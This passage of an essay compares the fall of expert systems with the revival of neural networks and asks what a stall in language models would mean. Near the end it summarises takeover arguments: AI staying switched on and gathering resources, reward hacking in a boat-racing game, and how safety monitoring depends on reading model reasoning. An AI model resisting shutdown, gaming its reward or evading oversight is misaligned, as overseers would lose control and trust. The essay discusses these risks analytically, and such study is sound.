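The closest modern relative of Cyc is Mathlib, a library of mathematics in the programming language Lean. Volunteers began it in 2017 and wrote its definitions, theorems and proofs largely by hand. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks every step of a proof and rejects any proof with a gap. Cyc had no comparable test for an assertion such as "people react only to events they are aware of", which is one reason a program could not safely extend Cyc on its own.

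Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports that in August 2026 dozens of copies of Claude worked together to write a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof builds on Mathlib but, at 13 million lines, is more than five times its size. People guided the mathematics only with occasional instructions about what to do next. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had a five-year grant for the same task, searched the code for signs of cheating, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

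Language models can also do the knowledge engineer's job of translating between a specialist and a formal language. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading model can use to check their own papers in Lean. AT&T's developers had wanted the product experts behind PROSE to be similarly independent of knowledge engineers.

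Maintenance has changed in a similar way. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) describes an archive of 211 Lean projects that AI agents maintain. People wrote 70 of the projects, AI wrote 102, and 39 are mixed. When a new version of Lean came out, 97 of the 191 projects then in the archive stopped compiling. Repair agents fixed them, with some further work to make the parts fit together. Constant change of this sort kept DEC's rule-writers busy.

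People still review every addition to Mathlib, which limits how fast it can grow. *MathlibPR* (2026) reports a queue of about 300 contributions and a typical wait of two weeks. The kernel can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that a definition means what mathematicians intend or that others can build on it. The Fermat proof is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support formalising mathematics with AI but warn that rushing could do lasting damage. In Tau Ceti, a newer library, AI also reviews contributions, while people check the plans and write the rubric that the AI reviewers follow.

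Claude's Fermat proof needed Mathlib, but AI's ability in mathematics doesn't rest mainly on it. Of the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026, only about 45% came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI may still have used Lean to train the model. Lean mainly helps by showing whether a proof is right. After an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in Lean in November, mathematicians could start by running it through a checker (Breitner, *Riemann con leche*, 2026).

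### Has the bottleneck moved or gone?

These cases can be read as evidence that the bottleneck has moved to training data. Foody argues that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve, because models don't inherently contain the knowledge of how a task is done or how a particular company does it. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* reports that only 208 of 923 American occupations have at least one task with five or more test questions in the public benchmarks it covers. On this view, specialists still have to supply much of the missing knowledge, one example or criterion at a time.

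Foody sells this kind of work, but his customers do pay for it, which shows that specialists' knowledge is valuable. It doesn't show that progress depends on that knowledge. A better rubric can be worth paying for even if it improves a model only slightly, because the model may have hundreds of millions of users, whereas a new XCON rule helped one manufacturer. The spending is also modest by the industry's standards. At its rate in early 2026, Mercor would earn about $1.2 billion a year, while Senator cites a figure of more than $252 billion for corporate investment in AI in 2024.

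The other reading is that the bottleneck has largely gone. Language models get most of their knowledge from text that people wrote for each other, including the everyday knowledge that Cyc's staff spent decades entering. They have also begun to write the skill files, graphs and proofs that people would once have had to write.

The second reading fits general knowledge and work that a program can check, such as proofs and tasks with automatic tests. The first is still persuasive where only a specialist can judge an answer or where the knowledge is private to one company. On checkable tasks, skills written by agents caught up with those written by people within months, so the range of work where people must supply the knowledge is probably shrinking.

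On either reading, hand-built knowledge has not regained a central role. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed almost half of the SkillsBench tasks without any skill files, whereas MYCIN's engine could not have recommended treatment for any patient without its rules.

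## Could people at the time tell an ended route from a delayed one?

It is easy to see in 2026 that hand-written rules never regained their central role in AI, but between 1984 and 1990 well-informed people disagreed about whether the expert systems industry was even in serious trouble. Those who expected trouble rarely asked what kind it would be. On a delayed route, a method stalls because it lacks something and recovers when that arrives. On an ended route, progress stays slow and researchers reach the goal by another method. The two look much the same early in a stall, because in both cases sales fall, sponsors withdraw and researchers leave.

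### The 1984 warning

*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel on the risk of a backlash, held at the main American AI association's 1984 conference in Austin, Texas. The panel included John McDermott, who wrote R1, and Drew McDermott of Yale, who opened with a worst case for 1989. In this scenario, Strategic Computing collapses because its self-driving vehicles "fail to roll", the Fifth Generation project makes no progress, every start-up fails, and companies such as Texas Instruments lose interest. Researchers can no longer get money for AI and hurriedly rename their projects. Some people already called such a collapse an "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

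Much of this happened within a few years of the date he gave. DARPA abandoned its vehicle in 1987, Texas Instruments stopped selling Lisp machines in 1991, and vendors began to avoid the term "expert systems". But some start-ups lasted for decades, and government funding never stopped completely.

Drew McDermott did not think the scenario likely, "nor even a milder version of it", so it should not count as a successful forecast. He described it so that his colleagues would try to prevent it. His evidence was the unease of researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years, and he argued that people who had heard too many promises might stop paying. That could happen to a good method as easily as to a bad one, so even a confident forecast of a winter would not have shown whether expert systems would recover from it.

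The other panellists also talked mostly about money. Roger Schank of Yale thought that large companies were staffing AI groups with people who had little training in AI, and that the companies' presidents would complain to senior defence officials when the groups disappointed them. Ron Ohlander of DARPA correctly expected a shakeout among hardware makers and expert systems companies, but thought government funding would probably increase. John McDermott doubted there would be a backlash, because he thought disappointed customers would simply become better informed. When someone in the audience asked for examples of successful systems other than R1, he named several at other companies but said he did not know how those companies were using them.

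B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University came closest to asking whether the method had a limit. He complained that people saw a few working systems and assumed progress needed only more of the same, such as 30,000 rules running on faster machines. He thought researchers' theories of knowledge and how to use it were too weak for that. He expected an "AI dusk" instead of a winter. Useful products would be about 10% AI and 90% other software, and might separate from AI research altogether. This description fits today's business rule engines fairly well.

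### Butler Cox in 1983 and 1987

Butler Cox, a London consultancy, wrote reports on computing for large subscribing companies. For the Butler Cox Foundation's *Expert Systems* (1983), three consultants spoke to more than 20 specialists, including John McDermott. The consultants listed 41 expert systems and judged that only R1 had had a real commercial impact. They correctly forecast that expert systems would not revolutionise data processing within five years.

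Their reasons were better than the forecast itself. They listed seven things that had to improve before expert systems could become more widely useful:

- ways of acquiring knowledge and understanding ordinary language
- ways of representing knowledge
- methods for handling uncertainty
- understanding of human judgement and perception
- ways of choosing suitable problems
- the supply of trained staff
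- the price of hardware.

They thought only the last was virtually certain. They also warned that a large knowledge base would be as hard to maintain as to build, and that adding knowledge never ends, as R1's growth had shown.

In the long run, they wanted a program that could read a specialist's text and write the rules itself. Richard Duda, who had worked on PROSPECTOR, an expert system for finding minerals, told them that even 20 years was an optimistic estimate. The consultants concluded that expert systems would mark the start of a revolution if research in fields such as induction went as well as researchers hoped. Otherwise they might be "little more than a passing fad". A reader in 1983 could have seen from this that progress in getting knowledge into machines was the thing to watch.

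One of the three consultants, Charles Chang, also led the research for Butler Cox Foundation's *Expert Systems in Business* (1987). The report came out that October, six months after the Lisp machine company LMI filed for bankruptcy, and urged companies to start using expert systems at once. Chang's team interviewed 58 organisations and 24 suppliers, and 104 member companies answered a questionnaire. Of the members, 13% had an expert system in operation and 62% were developing one or trying one out.

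The suppliers' figures were less reliable. Suppliers who answered a separate survey claimed 4,400 applications, but two of the suppliers accounted for 3,500. Chang's team accepted the other 900 and reported that nearly a third of the applications had at least 5,000 rules or the equivalent. XCON, the industry's showpiece, had 6,200 rules that year after more than eight years of work, so it is hard to believe that hundreds of other systems were almost as large.

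The team also knew of evidence against its conclusion. In December 1986 *New Scientist* had run an article headed "Expert systems: the bubble bursts", which quoted an American supplier's warning of an AI winter. In May 1987 the head of Britain's Alvey programme had lowered his forecast for 1990. Against this, the team cited five market research firms that all predicted rapid growth. But market researchers did not agree even on the size of the existing market. Their estimates of American spending in 1986 ranged from $400 million to $1 billion.

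Prices and software had improved most since 1983. A company could now buy an expert-system shell for a few hundred dollars and run it on an ordinary PC. Butler Cox Foundation consultants expected most of the remaining limitations, such as slow PCs and poor links to other programs, to disappear within about three years. They did not expect acquiring and maintaining knowledge to become easier so soon. They had described this obstacle in 1983 and still recognised it, but the growing number of projects had persuaded them that it mattered less. They were right that rules would become part of ordinary business software. However, most of the commercial systems that Gill later traced from a catalogue of the same year were out of use by 1992.

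### Why rising sales misled

In January 1990, Paul Harmon wrote in his newsletter for Cutter Information Corp. that "the AI winter is over." He expected 1991 and 1992 to be even better than 1990, and expert systems to be important to companies' success throughout the decade. Sales of shells were still rising, several hundred substantial systems were in use, and the weaker vendors had gone or were failing. But Aion and AICorp, the vendors he thought best placed, merged in 1992, and a larger company soon absorbed them. In 2018 Harmon said that the demand had never appeared.

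Harmon's sales figures measured the wrong thing, because a company buys a shell before it has written any rules and several years before it knows what they will cost to maintain. He attributed some of the growth in 1989 to companies that had chosen one standard shell and bought licences for many users. A company makes such a purchase once, and it shows only that the company intends to build expert systems.

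Harmon's own forecasts for 1989 had been too high, which was a warning. He had projected sales of 400 mainframe shells and 7,000 mid-size ones, but he now estimated that vendors had sold 237 and 4,500. He thought companies were just waiting to finish their systems before buying more mainframe copies, so he projected 400 again for 1990. This was a reasonable explanation, but sales would have looked the same if the companies were never going to finish their systems.

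Harmon also graded his 11 predictions for 1989, counting eight as right, one as mostly right and two as wrong. Most were about which products would do well over the next twelve months, so a good score was little evidence about the next ten years. One of the correct predictions was that neural networks would interest researchers but find few commercial uses. It did not indicate that neural networks had far more room to improve than expert systems did.

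### Neural networks, written off twice

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable weight. During training, a program changes the weights until the network gives the right answers to a set of examples. Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron, from the late 1950s, connected a 400-pixel camera to eight outputs through 512 adjustable weights, according to historian Thomas Haigh's article *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM.

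In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published a book on what such machines could not do. For example, a single unit could not respond only when exactly one of two inputs was on. The unit adds up the weights of the inputs that are on and responds if the total exceeds a threshold.

1. It must respond to either input alone, so both weights, w₁ and w₂, must be greater than t.
2. It must stay silent when neither input is on, so t cannot be less than 0.
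3. With both inputs on, the total is w₁ + w₂. This is more than 2t, and so more than t, which means the unit responds when it should not.

No choice of weights avoids this, but adding a layer does. One unit in that layer turns on when at least one input is on, and another turns on only when both are. The final unit responds to the first unless the second is on.

The extra layer was hard to train because a wrong answer doesn't show which of the earlier weights to change. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, describes how researchers tried and failed to solve this problem in the mid-1960s, before Minsky and Papert's book appeared. The book analysed networks with a single layer of adjustable weights and offered only a pessimistic guess about deeper ones, but many people took it as proof that the whole approach was useless. Olazaran argues that neural networks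 lost partly because of the evidence and partly because their supporters had failed to win over the funding agencies.

The solution was backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers from the error in the output, calculating how much each weight contributed to it. Geoffrey Hinton, who led the later revival, gives its history in a lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*. Two control theorists, Bryson and Ho, invented a simpler, linear version in the late 1960s. Paul Werbos went to their lectures and published a general version in a 1974 thesis, but met resistance when he proposed using it for neural networks. Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams reinvented the method in 1981, tried it on one problem, got poor results and gave it up. Hinton tried it again in 1985 and found it worked fairly well. The group's 1986 paper revived interest in the field, twelve years after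 Werbos's thesis.

The second decline followed a commercial success. Bell Labs trained networks to read handwritten digits, using examples from the US Postal Service, and in 1996 the technology went into machines that read bank cheques. At one point these machines read more than 10% of the cheques deposited in the United States, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. But researchers had little success with larger and more complex images, and many turned to support vector machines, a newer learning method that took less skill to use, gave repeatable results and had a better theory behind it. Simpler models also performed about as well as neural networks, according to course notes from the University of British Columbia.

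In the 1990s, an outsider would have seen little difference between the two methods. Symbolic AI, the tradition that included expert systems, and neural networks were both out of fashion because both "seemed to have flopped", according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*. All sixteen Turing Award committees from 1995 to 2010 passed over AI, according to Communications of the ACM.

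Even specialists were unsure what neural networks lacked. In 1995 Larry Jackel, who headed the Bell Labs group, bet Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of support vector machines, that by 2000 there would be a theory of why large networks worked. Vapnik bet that nobody would be using them by 2005, and both men lost. In the lecture slides *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, written with Srivastava and colleagues, Hinton says that computers were thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. The networks were also too small, and their starting weights were badly chosen, so the error signal faded as it passed back through the layers.

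Hinton was explaining his own method's earlier failure after it had succeeded, so his account needs some support from other sources. In *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*, Liu quotes another researcher, who first heard Hinton speak in about 1981 and gives a similar explanation. He or she thought computing power had made the biggest difference, followed by data, and that the algorithms had improved only slightly.

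Most of what neural networks had lacked came from outside AI. Control theory supplied an early form of the training method. The web supplied photographs, which Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues paid people to label for the ImageNet collection. The computer games industry funded graphics chips that also happened to suit neural networks. In 2012 Hinton and two students trained a network on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, using two graphics cards made for games. The correct label was among its top five guesses for about 85% of the test images, compared with 74% for the best rival entry. Neural networks soon became the dominant method in AI.

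Neural network researchers also did some of the work themselves. In the late 2000s Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio led a Canadian research programme whose members found better ways to set a deep network's starting weights.

### Four questions to ask about a stall

The two histories suggest four questions that might distinguish a delayed route from an ended one.

| Question | Expert systems in 1990 | Neural networks in the late 1990s | Could people answer it at the time? |
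|---|---|---|---|
| Does the limiting input get cheaper by itself? | No. Specialists' time stayed expensive. | Yes. Computing power and data became cheaper. | Yes for expert systems. For neural networks, only by guessing the right limit. |
| Does each addition make the next one easier? | No. More rules were harder to maintain. | Apparently not. Extra layers were hard to train. | Yes, but the answer for neural networks was misleading. |
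| Does a rival already do better on some tasks? | Yes, for example in speech recognition. | Yes, support vector machines. | Yes |
| Do researchers keep working through the lean years? | Yes, on Cyc for example. | Yes, in Canada and elsewhere. | Only in hindsight for expert systems. Partly for neural networks, which had survived the 1970s. |

The price of the limiting input is the most useful of these. Feigenbaum had warned in 1980 that knowledge acquisition was the bottleneck, and Butler Cox's consultants had pointed out in 1983 that hardware was the only input sure to improve. From these two points, anyone in 1990 could have correctly predicted that cheap computers would not revive expert systems.

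But the question only helps if people know what the limiting input is. When Jackel and Vapnik made their bets about neural networks in 1995, neither bet on faster computers. In the 1970s neural networks mainly lacked a training method, and they would have looked finished because new ideas don't arrive as predictably as computing gets cheaper. A rival method can also make an input easier to get. Language models can now write down some of the knowledge that once had to come from interviews, but no one could have counted on that in 1990.

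People could also see in time that expert systems were becoming harder to add to. By 1987 DEC was rewriting XCON because the program had become so hard to change. But judging neural networks the same way in 1998 would have given the wrong answer, because adding layers usually made a network harder to train without making it much better. Researchers later found a remedy for the error signal fading as it passed back through the layers, whereas a larger set of rules always has more possible interactions to check. Before they found that remedy, it was hard to know that the two problems differed in this way.

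The success of a rival method did not show whether a route had ended or was only delayed. By 1984 IBM had a statistical program that could transcribe speech using a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Its training text included 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed for its defense in antitrust cases. By about 1992, according to Communications of the ACM, statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in language research. But support vector machines displaced neural networks in much the same way, and neural networks later returned.

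Asking what is holding the rival back is more informative. IBM's program needed a mainframe and a whole night to process one sentence, but cheaper computers were bound to reduce that problem. A support vector machine adjusts only one layer of weights. Hinton and colleagues argue that it therefore can't build up layers of features, which matters for data with as much structure as images and speech. Someone could have made this argument in 1998, but a sceptic could have replied that deep networks weren't building up such layers successfully either.

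People also could not tell a delayed route from an ended one by whether researchers kept working on it, because persistence is no evidence that the missing input will ever become available. A method is more likely to revive if someone is still working on it when that input becomes available, as Hinton, LeCun and Bengio were with neural networks. But Lenat's team kept working on Cyc for about 40 years without a similar recovery.

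In 1990, people had good reasons to think that expert systems had more fundamental problems than weak vendors. The same reasoning would probably have led people to give up on neural networks in the 1970s, and perhaps again in the late 1990s. Someone who used it without knowing the outcomes could easily have been right about expert systems and wrong about neural networks, and so done no better than someone who declared every stalled method finished.

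### What two cases can't show

Historians write about neural networks because they recovered and about expert systems because they failed famously, so these two cases can't show how often stalled methods recover. Estimating that would require listing the methods that had stalled by a certain date, without knowing what became of them, and then counting the recoveries. The list would include methods that few people now remember. One possible entry, from Communications of the ACM, is artificial life, which tried to reproduce evolution and other biological processes in software. It attracted a lot of interest in the early 1990s and then faded as a field.

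The four questions have a similar weakness, because they come from the same two cases used to test them. If each answer were a coin toss, any one question would classify both methods correctly a quarter of the time, and the chance that at least one of the four would do so is 1 − (3/4)⁴, or about 68%. A question that fits both cases in hindsight is therefore only weakly supported by that fit. The better reason to take the price of the limiting input seriously is that it explains how a method could recover without a new idea.

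The outcomes may not be final either. Neural networks took 43 years to get from Minsky and Papert's book to the ImageNet result, with a partial recovery in between, and the market for Lisp machines began to collapse only 39 years ago. The length of the stall therefore does not by itself show that hand-written rules are an ended route. Stronger evidence that they are is that learned systems have since reached most of the goals that expert-system builders were pursuing.

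## What would the case imply if progress in language models stalled?

Language models now hold the place in AI that expert systems held in the mid-1980s. They attract most of the money, and many researchers expect them to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. If their progress stalled, someone could use the history of expert systems to argue that it might never resume:

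1. Expert systems were the leading method in AI, and they ran into a limit of their own, the cost of turning specialists' knowledge into rules.
2. Cheaper computers and new investment in AI did not remove that limit.
3. Researchers reached most of the original goals decades later by a different method, learning from data.
4. Language models may also have a limit that money and hardware cannot remove.
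5. A stall in language models could therefore end that route to advanced AI, instead of just postponing its results.

The history shows only that a leading method could stall for decades, since this has happened at least once. Even the second premise is only partly tested, because the new investment went to neural networks instead of rules. The fate of expert systems doesn't establish whether language models have a similar limit.

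### Critics who expect a dead end

The best-known critic is Yann LeCun, who helped keep neural network research going when it was out of fashion. In early 2025, while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he said that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models) (Fortune, 2025). He later left and started a company, AMI Labs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers language models a dead end and wants to build "world models" instead.

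A world model is a system that learns how its surroundings behave and predicts what an action will lead to. In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun explained why he thinks AI needs one, according to a report on the Chinese news site iFeng (2026). He said that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, but nobody has built a car that can drive itself in all conditions, or a robot that can do a task without any training. Language models predict the next word. LeCun accepts that this works very well in programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but thinks most information about the physical world is much less predictable.

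LeCun's design reduces images or words to an abstract summary and predicts how the summary will change, instead of predicting every pixel or word. The AI news site Transformer reports in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) that a robot running one version of the design moved objects it had never seen before.

The driving comparison leaves out the sixteen years a teenager has already spent watching and moving things. LeCun could reply that a world model would supply exactly this experience. But it is also unclear how far language models lack world models. In 2022, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and found that its internal activity represented the board. In a later study, a network gave almost perfect driving directions for New York City, yet its internal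 map was full of nonsensical routes.

Richard Sutton objects that language models learn from human text instead of their own experience. Their weights stop changing after training, so they don't learn from their successes and mistakes at work. David Silver, who studied under Sutton, led DeepMind's research on reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. In April 2026 he raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build AI that learns this way without any human data. The best evidence for his plan is AlphaZero, a 2017 program that started with no examples of play and beat specialised programs at several games. But most work lacks the fixed rules and clear winner of a game.

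Gary Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols, as he and Doug Lenat proposed in 2023. Yuan Cao, formerly of DeepMind, founded Unreasonable Labs to try something similar. Cao compares a language model to a net that always has some holes, however tightly it is woven. The company says its system proposed a butterfly-wing structure for a sheet that had to be strong, flexible and light. But two journalists at Transformer got a similar proposal from Claude Opus 4.8, and scientists had been publishing papers on such structures for decades.

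The critics of language models agree that something is missing but disagree about what. Expert systems were easier to judge on this point, because by 1983 both supporters and outsiders had named knowledge acquisition as a main obstacle.

### The AAAI survey

In March 2025 the AAAI, the association whose 1984 conference had discussed an AI winter, published a survey of researchers. Seventy-six percent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that over 60% thought a system approaching human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic.

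The 76% is an imperfect measure of what researchers think of language models, because the question covered all current approaches and was only about scaling them up. A researcher who expected language models to reach AGI with one or two new ideas could also have answered "unlikely".

Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% were from academia and 53% were from North America. They could choose which topics to answer questions on, and only 31%, or about 147 people, chose AI with physical bodies, according to the chapter on that topic in AAAI (2025). The AGI result may also come from far fewer than 475 people.

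The results are also old for this field, since the panel behind the report worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, before most of the recent progress in agents. Academic opinion has been wrong about a stalled method before, when it dismissed neural networks. The survey is good evidence that doubts about scaling were common among researchers, but it does little to show that those doubts were right.

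Most respondents favoured symbolic methods, the tradition to which expert systems belonged, but some may not have had hand-written rules in mind. A language model already uses symbolic tools when it writes and runs a program or checks its proof in Lean.

### The evidence to December 2026

The argument from precedent assumes a stall, and language models have not stalled. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of software tasks that a model can complete about half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. For the best models, that length rose from about one hour in early 2025 to about fourteen hours in February 2026, when METR's tasks were becoming too easy to give a precise figure. In July, the publication Transformer found little hard evidence that scaling would stop working soon.

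Results since then have been stronger still, including Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in August and the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

These results count against one theory of where language models will stop improving. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argued in *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) that their power comes almost entirely from imitating human text. He thought this should bring them quickly up to existing human knowledge, but that it was unclear how they would get much further. He gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that billions of dollars might not have solved, but AI proved it 17 months later.

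Byrnes could reply that imitation did not produce the proof. Much of the recent progress comes from rewarding models for correct answers, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. Byrnes predicted that this method would not take language models to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything), and it is not yet known whether this is true. But language models have not been limited to existing human knowledge in mathematics.

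In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) thought it plausible that within three to five years language models might surpass human experts at most or all economically valuable intellectual work, but also that they might become better and cheaper only in ordinary ways. Less than two years later, progress looks much more like the first outcome, though the models do not yet surpass experts at most of that work.

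This is better evidence than the rising sales of shells that misled Paul Harmon in 1990, because it measures what the systems can do instead of what customers hope to do with them. But most of it comes from mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and the current training method works best. Someone who looked only at these fields could miss a stall elsewhere.

Critics have therefore had to say more precisely what they expect. Byrnes predicted in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023) that language models would "plateau", but in June 2026 he added that he regretted the word. He pointed out that chess programs get stronger with every version and are not going to take over the world. He now says that language models may keep improving at some things while always remaining bad at others that matter. XCON similarly gained thousands of rules but came no closer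 to doing anything other than configuring computers.

### What would play the part of the bottleneck?

Language models depend on several inputs that could one day hold them back, as the cost of specialists' time held back expert systems.

| Possible limit | Is it getting cheaper? | What developers do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Text written by people | No. Developers have already used most of what is easy to get. | Let models practise on problems that a program can check |
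| Specialists' judgement of answers | No. Specialists' time is still expensive. | Have models draft marking criteria and apply them |
| Learning on the job | Unclear. It may need a new idea. | Give agents notes and skill files, and train new models often |
| Experience of the physical world | Probably, but slowly. | Pay people to film everyday tasks, and simulate environments |

Cheaper computing helps most with the shortage of text. Each problem whose answer a program can check gives a model something new to learn from, and unlike writing rules by hand, this mainly requires computing power. But it only works where someone can write a program to check the answer. According to Transformer, models still struggle in open-ended situations with no clear right answer, which people handle all the time.

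The inability to learn on the job is the most plausible limit that money might not remove. Developers could train each new model on what copies of the previous one had learned at work, but the new model could also learn their mistakes. If nobody finds a good solution, language models could end up like neural networks in the 1970s, needing a new idea more than cheaper hardware.

It is therefore reasonable to think that language models have a limit of their own, but no such limit is stopping their progress yet. XCON, by contrast, was already very hard to change by 1987.

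It might also be hard to tell whether the method had ended. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, gives about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new designs. If developers added a missing idea to a language model, some people would call the result a new method and others a better language model. Language models have already absorbed reinforcement learning in this way. The end of expert systems was clearer, because the neural networks that eventually replaced them did not use rules.

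### Three ways for the boom to end

The boom in language models could end without a stall in the method. Senator distinguishes three ways a boom can end:

- **Disillusionment.** Expectations were unrealistic and people stop believing them. Investment and research money dry up, and researchers avoid the term "AI". Senator thinks this happened to expert systems.
- **Realism.** The boom deflates slowly as people learn what the technology can and can't do. It becomes a component of larger systems.
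- **Explosion.** The technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did after the hype of the late 1990s.

Senator hopes for realism and thinks it is by far the most likely outcome, but he does not rule out an explosion. He also shows how quickly research has come to depend on one method. The number of AAAI conference papers with large language models in the title rose from one in 2022 and two in 2023 to 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. Expert systems never appeared in nearly as many titles, though the conferences of the early 1980s were much smaller.

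Companies' early results were less impressive. Senator cites a finding from MIT's NANDA project that 95% of companies' generative AI trials were failing. But a trial can fail because a company doesn't know how to use the program, and the figure dates from before agents could reliably do long tasks.

A financial crash would not show that language models had reached their limit, because companies that charge too little can go bankrupt while their models are still improving. In June 2026 LeCun warned of a "big bubble explosion" unless AI companies raised their prices (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). Such a crash would lead to disillusionment in Senator's terms, but the method could recover as soon as somebody found a way to pay for it. A stall in the method would be harder to recover from, and might not become obvious until after the money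 had gone.

### Does the danger depend on the method?

Some people forecast catastrophe by assuming that scaling will keep improving language models as it has recently, until they outperform people at almost everything within a few years. They argue that nobody will know how to control the models by then. A lasting stall would undermine this forecast, especially its date. It would also weaken the assumption that only a few companies with enormous data centres could build a dangerous system.

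An older argument for expecting people to lose control of AI applies to capable systems in general, not just language models. As AAAI summarises it, people find it very hard to specify what they want, like King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. A capable AI system is therefore likely to pursue a goal that differs from theirs. Staying switched on and acquiring resources would help it achieve almost any goal, and people may be unable to stop a system more capable than they are. In 1951, before anyone had built an expert system, Alan Turing said that we should expect machines to take control. That worry has outlasted expert systems, which were once a leading method.

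Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this position. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but they write in *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, on the book's website, that they did not set out "to warn people about LLMs in particular". They discuss language models because they are the approach that currently works, and think another approach may reach superintelligence soon if language models don't.

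Byrnes complains that people often treat doubts about language models as an answer to the whole argument. His example is Sarah Constantin's essay "Why I am not an AI doomer". Constantin agreed that AGI was possible, that it would kill everyone by default, and that giving it human values might be impossible. She disputed only that AGI would arrive soon and through scaling language models.

A stall in progress would support Byrnes and LeCun's shared view that language models can't reach human-level intelligence, but it wouldn't help settle their disagreement about danger. Byrnes expects the successor to language models to be extremely dangerous, while LeCun has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

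But because the older argument doesn't depend on any particular method, it gives no date and needs a separate reason to think that some method will succeed. Byrnes's reason is that the human brain exists, so at least one algorithm can do what people do. This is a good reason to think AGI is possible, but it is little help in estimating when anyone will build it. A stall would therefore matter a great deal to someone deciding how urgently to act.

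### How long could a new method take?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander tries to quantify the delay. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. In one version of the rule, if t years have passed since the last big advance, the chance of waiting at least x more years is t/(t + x).

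The transformer was nine years old in 2026. The chance of waiting at least nine more years for an advance of that size is 9/18, or a half. The chance of waiting at least three is 9/12, which leaves a 25% chance that it comes sooner. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a median wait of 16 years for an equally important advance, and a 25% chance of one within about five. So even someone who is sure that language models can't reach AGI should not assume that AGI is many decades away.

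One way to forecast a successor is to count the years since some starting date and give it an even chance of arriving within the same number of years again. The history of expert systems shows how much the result depends on the starting date. In 1990, someone counting from the start of DENDRAL, 25 years earlier, would have predicted an even chance of a successor by 2015. That would have been a good forecast, since the ImageNet result came in 2012. But someone counting from the 1986 paper on backpropagation would have predicted an even chance by 1994.

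Alexander also gives a reason to expect a shorter delay this time. A lack of computing power held back neural networks, but a new method today could use the data centres that companies have already built for language models. He points out that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up.

A shortage of data could still delay a successor to language models. Oliver Cameron, who runs a world-model company called Odyssey, compares current world models to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. World models need much more data to improve, preferably first-person videos of ordinary tasks. Such videos are scarcer than text, so companies are paying people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do laundry. Like the builders of expert systems, these companies have to pay people to supply the knowledge their systems need, although the people only have to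 do the task, not explain it.

Language models might also help find their own successor, which expert systems could not do. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told Transformer that a language model might invent a way to learn on the job "because it's a researcher". He doesn't expect this soon, while others are betting on automated AI researchers within a year or two. Byrnes expects language models to remain useful tools, like a search engine or a programming library. The mathematical results of 2026 make that look too pessimistic, though finding a proof may be easier than finding a new method of learning, since a program can check each step of a proof.

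### A successor that is harder to inspect

If progress in language models stalled, AI research would probably continue, as it did after expert systems. The method that replaced expert systems was much more capable but much harder to inspect. MYCIN's WHY command worked by displaying a rule. It would not work on a language model, whose knowledge is spread over billions of numbers that Senator describes as difficult or impossible for people to examine.

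Some of today's safety work could become obsolete in the same way. Researchers read the reasoning that language models write out, but a system that plans with abstract summaries of the world may not write anything down. Safety testing also relies on a model's abilities staying roughly the same after release. Byrnes points out that a system that keeps learning could fail to understand something during a test and work it out later.

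Marblestone argues that language models also have an advantage that a successor might lack. They learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they pick up a rough version of ordinary human values that developers can then adjust. A system that learns only from rewards has no such starting point. In an early OpenAI experiment, programs trained on a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets, so they drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Marblestone thinks the world may have avoided a serious danger by commercialising language models first.

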